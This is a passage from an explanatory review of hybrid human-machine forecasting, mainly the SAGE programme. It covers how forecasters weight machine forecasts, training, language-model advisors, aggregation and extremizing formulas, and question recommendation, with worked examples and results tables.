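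The average α was 0.86. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance and the machine forecast is 90%. The forecaster's new forecast would then be 0.86 × 60% + 0.14 × 90% = 64.2%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.32 to 0.26, while copying the machine would have given 0.02. If it does not happen, the score worsens from 0.72 to 0.82, while copying would have given 1.62.

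In this model, seeing the machine forecast also narrows the spread of people's forecasts, multiplying their variance by α². The average variance fell from 0.073 to 0.052 with exposure to the machine forecasts, a ratio of 0.71, compared with the 0.74 that an α of 0.86 would give. The estimate of α already uses the spread of the forecasts, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. A narrower spread could mean fewer wild guesses, as the team intended, or a loss of useful variety.

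Abeliuk and colleagues avoided the problem with the second-trial percentiles by measuring skill on 126 separate questions that had no charts or machine forecasts. Their basic estimate of α was 0.85 for the more accurate half of forecasters and 0.93 for the rest, so skilled forecasters gave the machine about twice as much weight (15% against 7%). They were also better at recognising when it would help. When the machine's advantage over human forecasters rose by one standard deviation, skilled forecasters gave it 4.6 percentage points more weight, while the increase for less skilled forecasters was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

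People also trusted the machine more when it supported their existing view, meaning that its forecast leaned the same way as theirs but was closer to certainty. This added 7.6 points to the weight that less skilled people gave the machine, and 4.4 points to the weight that skilled people gave it. All these factors together explained less than a fifth of the variation in α.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups started with similar beliefs. Beger and Ward's figures cast doubt on this, because the chart-only volunteers also did better on questions where neither group saw anything. Estimating prior beliefs separately for skilled and less skilled people reduces the problem but may not remove it. Abeliuk and colleagues also acknowledge that a high α could mean either that people distrust the machine or that they are very confident in their own view.

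In the researchers' simulations, giving the machine more weight improved accuracy on questions where it beat most people, but reduced accuracy by at least as much on questions where it did not, so forecasters were not necessarily wrong to give it little weight. The researchers recommended showing forecasters how well the machine was likely to do on each question, based on the question's data source and format. That would help if the machine's reliability were predictable, but the team later had little success finding patterns that predicted it.

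### Training people to use the forecasts

The second trial included HABIT, a training course of about 30 minutes that used a cartoon story. It taught probabilistic reasoning, explained briefly how each model worked, and showed how to combine a machine forecast with personal knowledge. It warned against trusting the models too little or too much. Forecasters took it once, in their second active week, and could return to it later.

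SAGE randomly assigned people to take the course or to read popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice on improving accuracy. Afterwards the trained forecasters were more accurate on average, by 0.56 standard deviations (d = 0.56). If scores in both groups follow a normal curve, the average trained forecaster would beat about 71% of the untrained ones. The team also compared the groups' accuracy before the course to make sure the trained group had not started out better.

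People who saw the machine forecasts in an animated format were more accurate than those who saw them in a static one, and they attempted about 5% more questions.

This is the largest effect size in the team's main paper, and it is a good reason to require a short course. But the course also taught general forecasting skills, so the effect may not come from people learning to use machine forecasts better. Comparing questions with and without machine forecasts could help distinguish the two explanations.

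### Advice from language models

People who forecast with a language model can ask it for reasons, question its answer or request a number. Experiments suggest that people can gain more from such assistants than SAGE's forecasters did from a machine forecast shown as a line on a chart, but the results differ on who benefits.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six questions with numerical answers, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in a month. Some could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A comparison group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the comparison group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one.

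One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected these results. Without it, the reductions were 41% and 29%. The questions gave people no answer ranges, and some answers were wrong by orders of magnitude, so even poor advice could prevent a very large error. SAGE's fixed answer options and charts left less room for this kind of improvement.

Unlike the SAGE team, Schoenegger and colleagues found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled people. But they measured skill with only three short questions, so they could have missed a real difference. Results for the crowd's median forecast were mixed. With the Bitcoin question left out, the bad assistant reduced individual error but nearly doubled the error of the median, from 0.15 to 0.28. This exploratory result comes from five questions, but it is the pattern to expect when many people share the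 same bad advice.

A smaller experiment measured more directly how people weigh advice, by recording their forecasts before and after they saw it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people to make forecasts about the work of a city government. When two AI systems gave recommendations, people gave their initial judgment only about a third of the weight, compared with 86% in SAGE. But the task was a game in which they had little knowledge of their own to draw on. When getting advice from one of the systems took an extra step, some people did not take it, much like the SAGE forecasters who did not use the model controls.

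Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people who had language models with people who did not, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Converted to the Brier scale from 0 to 2, people working without AI averaged 0.29 and the models alone 0.11. The 42 people with access to a model fell into three groups:

| How they used the model | People | Brier score |
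|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.21 |
| Used it to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.63 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.08 |

The overall average for people with AI access works out to about 0.27, barely better than people without AI and much worse than the models alone. Those who reasoned with the model scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other perspectives. General cognitive ability did not predict accuracy among people with AI access. Ming sorted people into these groups after observing how they worked, and two of the groups had only nine members, so the differences may not reflect how they used the model.

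People who checked an earlier guess scored poorly, which resembles SAGE's finding that agreement with a prior view increases trust. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats Ming's results as preliminary and recommends that researchers test interaction design as a separate variable.

Ming tried one such design with another 30 people, using a small model that asked questions and withheld its answers. Of these people, 30% reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main experiment. People who would otherwise have adopted the model's answer scored 0.30, about the same as people without AI. Satisfaction was only around 1 to 2 on a 10-point scale, which would be a serious drawback in a system that depends on forecasters returning every week.

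## Combining the forecasts and spreading people over questions

Most of SAGE's 10% lead over the control group came from a better way of averaging people's forecasts and from a larger pool of people, some of whom had seen machine forecasts. Including machine forecasts in the average added little overall, but it protected accuracy when few people had answered a question. SAGE also steered people towards particular questions, which improved accuracy by up to 7%.

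### From many forecasts to one

The method came from IARPA's earlier ACE programme. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared prediction markets, where people trade contracts on an outcome, with polls, where people state probabilities. Market prices beat the plain average of the polled forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result.

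SAGE made the same three corrections and then brought in the machine. Benjamin and colleagues describe the calculation in roughly this order:

1. Keep only the newest 40% of the forecasts on a question, and let the weight of the older ones among these decay exponentially.
2. Give more weight to people with better accuracy records, people who update often and in small steps, and people who write longer reasons with more sources and numbers.
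3. Make each person's forecast a little less extreme, because individuals tend to be overconfident.
4. Average the forecasts and extremize the result, because averages tend to be underconfident.
5. Add the machine forecast with a weight of its own.

So on a question with 200 forecasts, only the last 80 count. If the weights halved every ten days, a forecast 20 days old would count a quarter as much as a new one. The second step uses people's habits as well as their scores, which helps early in a season, when too few questions have closed for anyone to have much of a record.

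Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, give a formula for this kind of average. Each forecast counts in proportion to

d × w^γ

where d is the decay for age, w is the person's weight and γ controls how unequal the weights are. In their version w is 1 divided by the person's average Brier score, so someone who averages 0.2 has a weight of 5 and someone who averages 0.4 has 2.5. With γ = 1 the first person counts twice as much as the second, and with γ = 2 four times as much. SAGE's winning slot made the weights more unequal as the season went on, when there was more evidence about who was accurate.

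### Extremizing

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts come out too cautious. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 95%, a forecaster can err much further down than up, so random errors pull the average towards 50%.

The other is that people hold different information. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. Someone with both pieces would forecast 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%, but the average is still 70%. If both had read the same news story, 70% would be right. The correct amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

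SAGE's main paper does not print its extremizing formula. A standard one multiplies the log odds of the combined probability p by a factor d:

log(q / (1 − q)) = d × log(p / (1 − p))

A factor above 1 moves the new probability q away from 50%, and a factor below 1 moves it towards 50%. For questions with several options, Huang and colleagues use a version that moves each probability away from an even spread.

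Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) set d to √3, or about 1.73, in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built from language models. This turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. The Brier score then improves from 0.18 to 0.07 if the event happens and worsens from 0.98 to 1.32 if it does not. Extremizing at this strength improved the system's Brier score from 0.228 to 0.217, converted to the scale from 0 to 2.

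SAGE did best with far less extremizing. Its winning slot moved combined forecasts towards the middle at the start of the season and extremized them only lightly by the end. With illustrative factors of 0.8 and 1.2, a forecast of 70% would become 66% early on and 73% late. Benjamin and colleagues concluded afterwards that this restraint distinguished their best method of combining human forecasts. It may have worked because SAGE's forecasters shared a lot of information, since they could read each other's reasons and many saw the same machine forecast. A builder with a new crowd should start with a factor near 1 and raise it only if a higher factor would have improved accuracy on closed questions.

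### How much a machine forecast counted

At first the team set the machine's weight as a fraction of the whole crowd's, for example a quarter. The winning slot instead treated a machine forecast as equal to a fixed number of average forecasters: eight on time series questions, and four on other questions, where the models were less sophisticated. If n average people give a combined probability h, the machine forecast is m and the machine counts as k people, the result is

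(n × h + k × m) / (n + k)

Take a time series question on which people say 0.60 and the machine 0.30. Leaving extremizing aside, the two rules give these results:

| People | Machine's share of the weight, eight-person rule | Result, eight-person rule | Result, machine at a quarter of the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 17% | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Under the eight-person rule, the machine forecast gets most of the weight when there are few human forecasts and little when there are many. Its share also rises when the human forecasts are old or come from people with poor records, because those forecasts carry less weight. This makes the rule vulnerable to faulty data, since on a question with two human forecasters, a machine forecast from the wrong data series would almost entirely determine the combined forecast.

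### Why a fixed rule beat most learned ones

The team chose its starting weights by testing them on past questions, and some slots adjusted them during the season. The team also tried methods that learned from many more inputs, such as the wording of questions and of the reasons people gave, but most did worse than the simple rule.

Benjamin and colleagues blame the complex methods' difficulties on the shortage of closed questions, which had also made it hard to compare models. These methods needed more closed questions for training, and the team had to retrain them mid-season when new data sources arrived. A rule with one or two parameters can be slightly wrong everywhere, but it is less likely to fit chance patterns in a sample of thirty questions.

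Anchor attention, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, was the exception. It is a neural network that sets a separate weight for each forecast on each question:

1. It turns the question's text into a list of 300 numbers, the average of standard numerical codes for its words. Questions on similar subjects get similar lists. This list is the "anchor".
2. It represents each forecast by its probabilities, a learned code for the person or model that made it, and features such as how many people have answered and how much they disagree.
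3. It scores how well each forecast's representation matches the anchor and the current date, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It combines the weighted forecasts into a probability for each option.

In the third step, a forecast with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Many attention networks compare every item in a sequence with the latest one, which suits language but here would give too much influence to whoever forecast last.

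Huang and colleagues tested the network on 375 questions from the competition, with 98,258 forecasts from 2,240 people as well as forecasts from three models. They trained it on four-fifths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and rotated until every question had served as a test:

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average with decay | 0.321 |
| Decay and extremizing | 0.319 |
| Decay, extremizing and track records | 0.304 |
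| Anchor attention | 0.251 |

The network's error was 17% lower than that of the best simple method. But it was trained on about 300 closed questions each time, and a live system has that many only late in a season. The researchers also split the data by question rather than by date, so the network could learn about a forecaster from questions that closed after the test question. The simple methods had the same advantage, but a network with many more parameters can exploit it more.

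Another test used only questions with both human and machine forecasts. The network scored 0.297 with people alone, 0.318 with models alone and 0.290 with both. When the researchers removed the codes that identify each forecaster, adding the models did not improve the score.

### The main result and its parts

These are the scores of the best slots in the second trial, over all 398 questions:

| Type of slot | Control group | SAGE | SAGE's reduction in error |
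|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.3398 | 0.3065 | 9.8% |
| Experimental | 0.3325 | 0.3052 | 8.2% |

The difference between the official slots is 0.126 standard deviations (d = 0.126), which is small next to the variation in scores from one question to another. To find out where it came from, Benjamin and colleagues reran the season with parts of SAGE added one at a time. The scores in this table are approximate, because they follow from the rounded gains in the paper:

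| Method and forecasters | Score | Share of the lead explained |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's best method, control forecasters | 0.340 | 0% |
| SAGE's human aggregation, control forecasters | 0.330 | 31% |
| SAGE's human aggregation, both crowds | 0.308 | 97% |
| Both crowds and machine forecasts | 0.3065 | 100% |

Almost a third of the lead, then, could have been gained without machines, by averaging the control group's forecasts differently.

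The largest gain came from pooling the two crowds, but it has more than one possible cause. Pooling roughly doubled the number of people, from 538 to 1,085. Of the 547 people added, 357 could see machine forecasts on the questions that had them, and 190 saw only charts. A fair test of the machine's contribution would have pooled the control group with another 547 people who had no aids, but the trial had no such group. "Hybrid beats human-only by 10%" therefore overstates the result, because the human-only side had half as many forecasters and a weaker method of averaging.

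The last 3% understates the machine's contribution, because some people had seen the models' forecasts and their own forecasts already reflected some of that information.

Benjamin and colleagues looked more closely at the questions covered by their strongest model, the cosine-transform ensemble. Forecasters who could see machine forecasts produced combined forecasts with 6% less error than forecasters who could not. Adding models during aggregation cut the error by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

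The 6% is surprising, given how little the machine forecasts helped the average individual. The aggregation gave extra weight to skilled people, who may have gained more from the machine forecasts, but the difference could also be due to chance.

### When forecasters are scarce

The team ran 20 simulations of a season with too many questions for the crowd to cover. They deleted random groups of forecasters from the questions with the strongest model, then recalculated the combined forecasts. Accuracy fell as the crowd shrank, but it fell less when machine forecasts were included. This is expected, because the weighting rule gives the machine forecasts a larger share when there are fewer human forecasters.

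This is a better argument for a hybrid than the small gain with a full crowd, but it applies only where a good model exists. Deleting forecasters at random also only roughly simulates asking more questions, because people choose what to answer and would leave some questions with very few forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues call the extent of the gain in scale an open hypothesis.

### Steering people towards questions

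Left to themselves, forecasters crowd onto popular questions. SAGE's recommender therefore gave each person a different ordering of the question list. It used three kinds of information:

- **Similarity between questions.** BERT, a language model released in 2018, turned each question's text into a list of numbers, and the system compared the lists by the angle between them. Two questions about oil prices would point in nearly the same direction.
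- **The person's accuracy** on similar questions in the past.
- **Activity**, meaning which questions this person and people with similar habits had chosen to answer.

The system also capped popular questions on which forecasters already agreed and hid them from further people, so that attention moved elsewhere.

The team compared personal recommendations with a common ordering by closing date and popularity. After about two months, forecasters who received the recommendations began to do consistently better, and their lead settled at around 7%. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the separate effects of the machine forecasts. But if the comparison used raw Brier scores, part of the gain could have come from steering people to easier questions.

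A simulation on the recorded forecasts tested two strategies. The first dropped a percentage of the worst performers each time a batch of questions closed. The second also capped the number of forecasts on popular questions.

| Strategy | Brier score | Forecasts used |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.397 | 100% |
| Random selection | 0.402 | 62% |
| Drop the worst performers | 0.376 | 61.4% |
| Drop the worst and cap popular questions | 0.375 | 37.8% |

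Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from dropping weak forecasters, while the cap saved effort without reducing accuracy. Discarding 38% of forecasts at random raised the error by only about 1%. If the number of forecasts matters so little, size alone probably does not explain the pooled crowd's advantage in the main result.

The simulation chose whom to drop using only questions that had already closed, which limited the role of hindsight. Hindsight could still have influenced the settings. Benjamin and colleagues describe the cap as an optimized number of people per question, and a cap tuned on one season may not suit the next. The simulation also only deleted forecasts, so it doesn't show what the excluded people would have done instead, such as answering neglected questions or leaving.

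The baseline of 0.397 is also much worse than the winning slot's 0.3065, which suggests that the baseline used a simpler averaging method. SAGE's full method already gave weak forecasters less weight, so dropping them would probably have helped it less than it helped the baseline.

Results from the ACE programme support the general idea of using a smaller, better crowd. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found that elite forecasters, the top 2% in earlier seasons, beat a crowd about three times as large in both prediction markets and polls. Finding those people took several seasons and thousands of participants, whereas each SAGE trial had to start with forecasters of unknown skill.

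Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, used SAGE's data to test a simpler way of saving effort. One person and a machine each answer yes or no. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When people are right with probability a, the machine with probability b, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

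ab + a²(1 − b) + a(1 − a)b

If each person is right 70% of the time (a = 0.70) and the machine 75% (b = 0.75), the combined method is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. It needs 1.4 human judgments on average, while the vote needs 2.42 if the third person votes only to break a tie.

On 52 questions from the competition, the procedure beat the three-person vote with 28% fewer human judgments. But it did worse than the machine alone, both on these questions and on the study's five other datasets. It also reduces probabilities to yes or no, which makes a forecast much less useful. The procedure makes the most sense where a person has to approve every answer.

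### Combining crowds with language models

A system built in 2026 could add a language model's forecast to every question. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied how much weight such a forecast should get when a crowd, market or statistical forecast g already exists. They move g part of the way towards the model's forecast f:

g + λ(f − g)

If the market's forecast is 70%, the model's is 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best λ is positive if the model's forecast tends to be higher than the market's when the market is too low, and lower when the market is too high. This can be true even if the model is less accurate than the market.

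On 4,974 yes-or-no questions, the best of four language models had 25% more error than the existing forecasts, but combining the models with those forecasts reduced the error by 3.35%. The reduction was about 7% for the crowd on the forecasting site INFER and too small to distinguish from zero for Polymarket. The models' total weight in the combination fell from 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 on those with the most, much as a machine's share falls under SAGE's eight-person rule.

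These were open models without web search, well behind the best current systems, so the weights given to them are probably too low for a system built today. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

Tiwari and colleagues also address SAGE's shortage of closed questions. They estimate one set of weights for all sources and another for each source, then mix the two. After n closed questions from a source, its own weights make up n/(n + 50) of the mix, so they have no influence at first and half the influence after 50 questions. More flexible methods did not do significantly better. Showing the models the existing forecast cut the benefit of combining by about half, which is a reason to collect each forecast before the forecaster sees any others.

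Combining forecasts does not always help. It helped on questions from heavily traded markets, where Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.252, the market price scored 0.222, and a mixture with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.212 (lower is better). On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.150 and the price 0.194, and mixing in the price worsened the system's score to 0.158. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) also reports that in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, averaging the forecasts of the best human expert and the best language model did worse than using that model alone.

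A system can also combine forecasts from several language models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes an earlier experiment with 31 questions in which the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of 925 people, although 31 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference. Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations included accurate models whose errors differed from the rest.

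Repeated runs of one model add even less. In Alur and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Under a rule like SAGE's, ten runs of the same model should therefore count for far less than ten separate forecasters.
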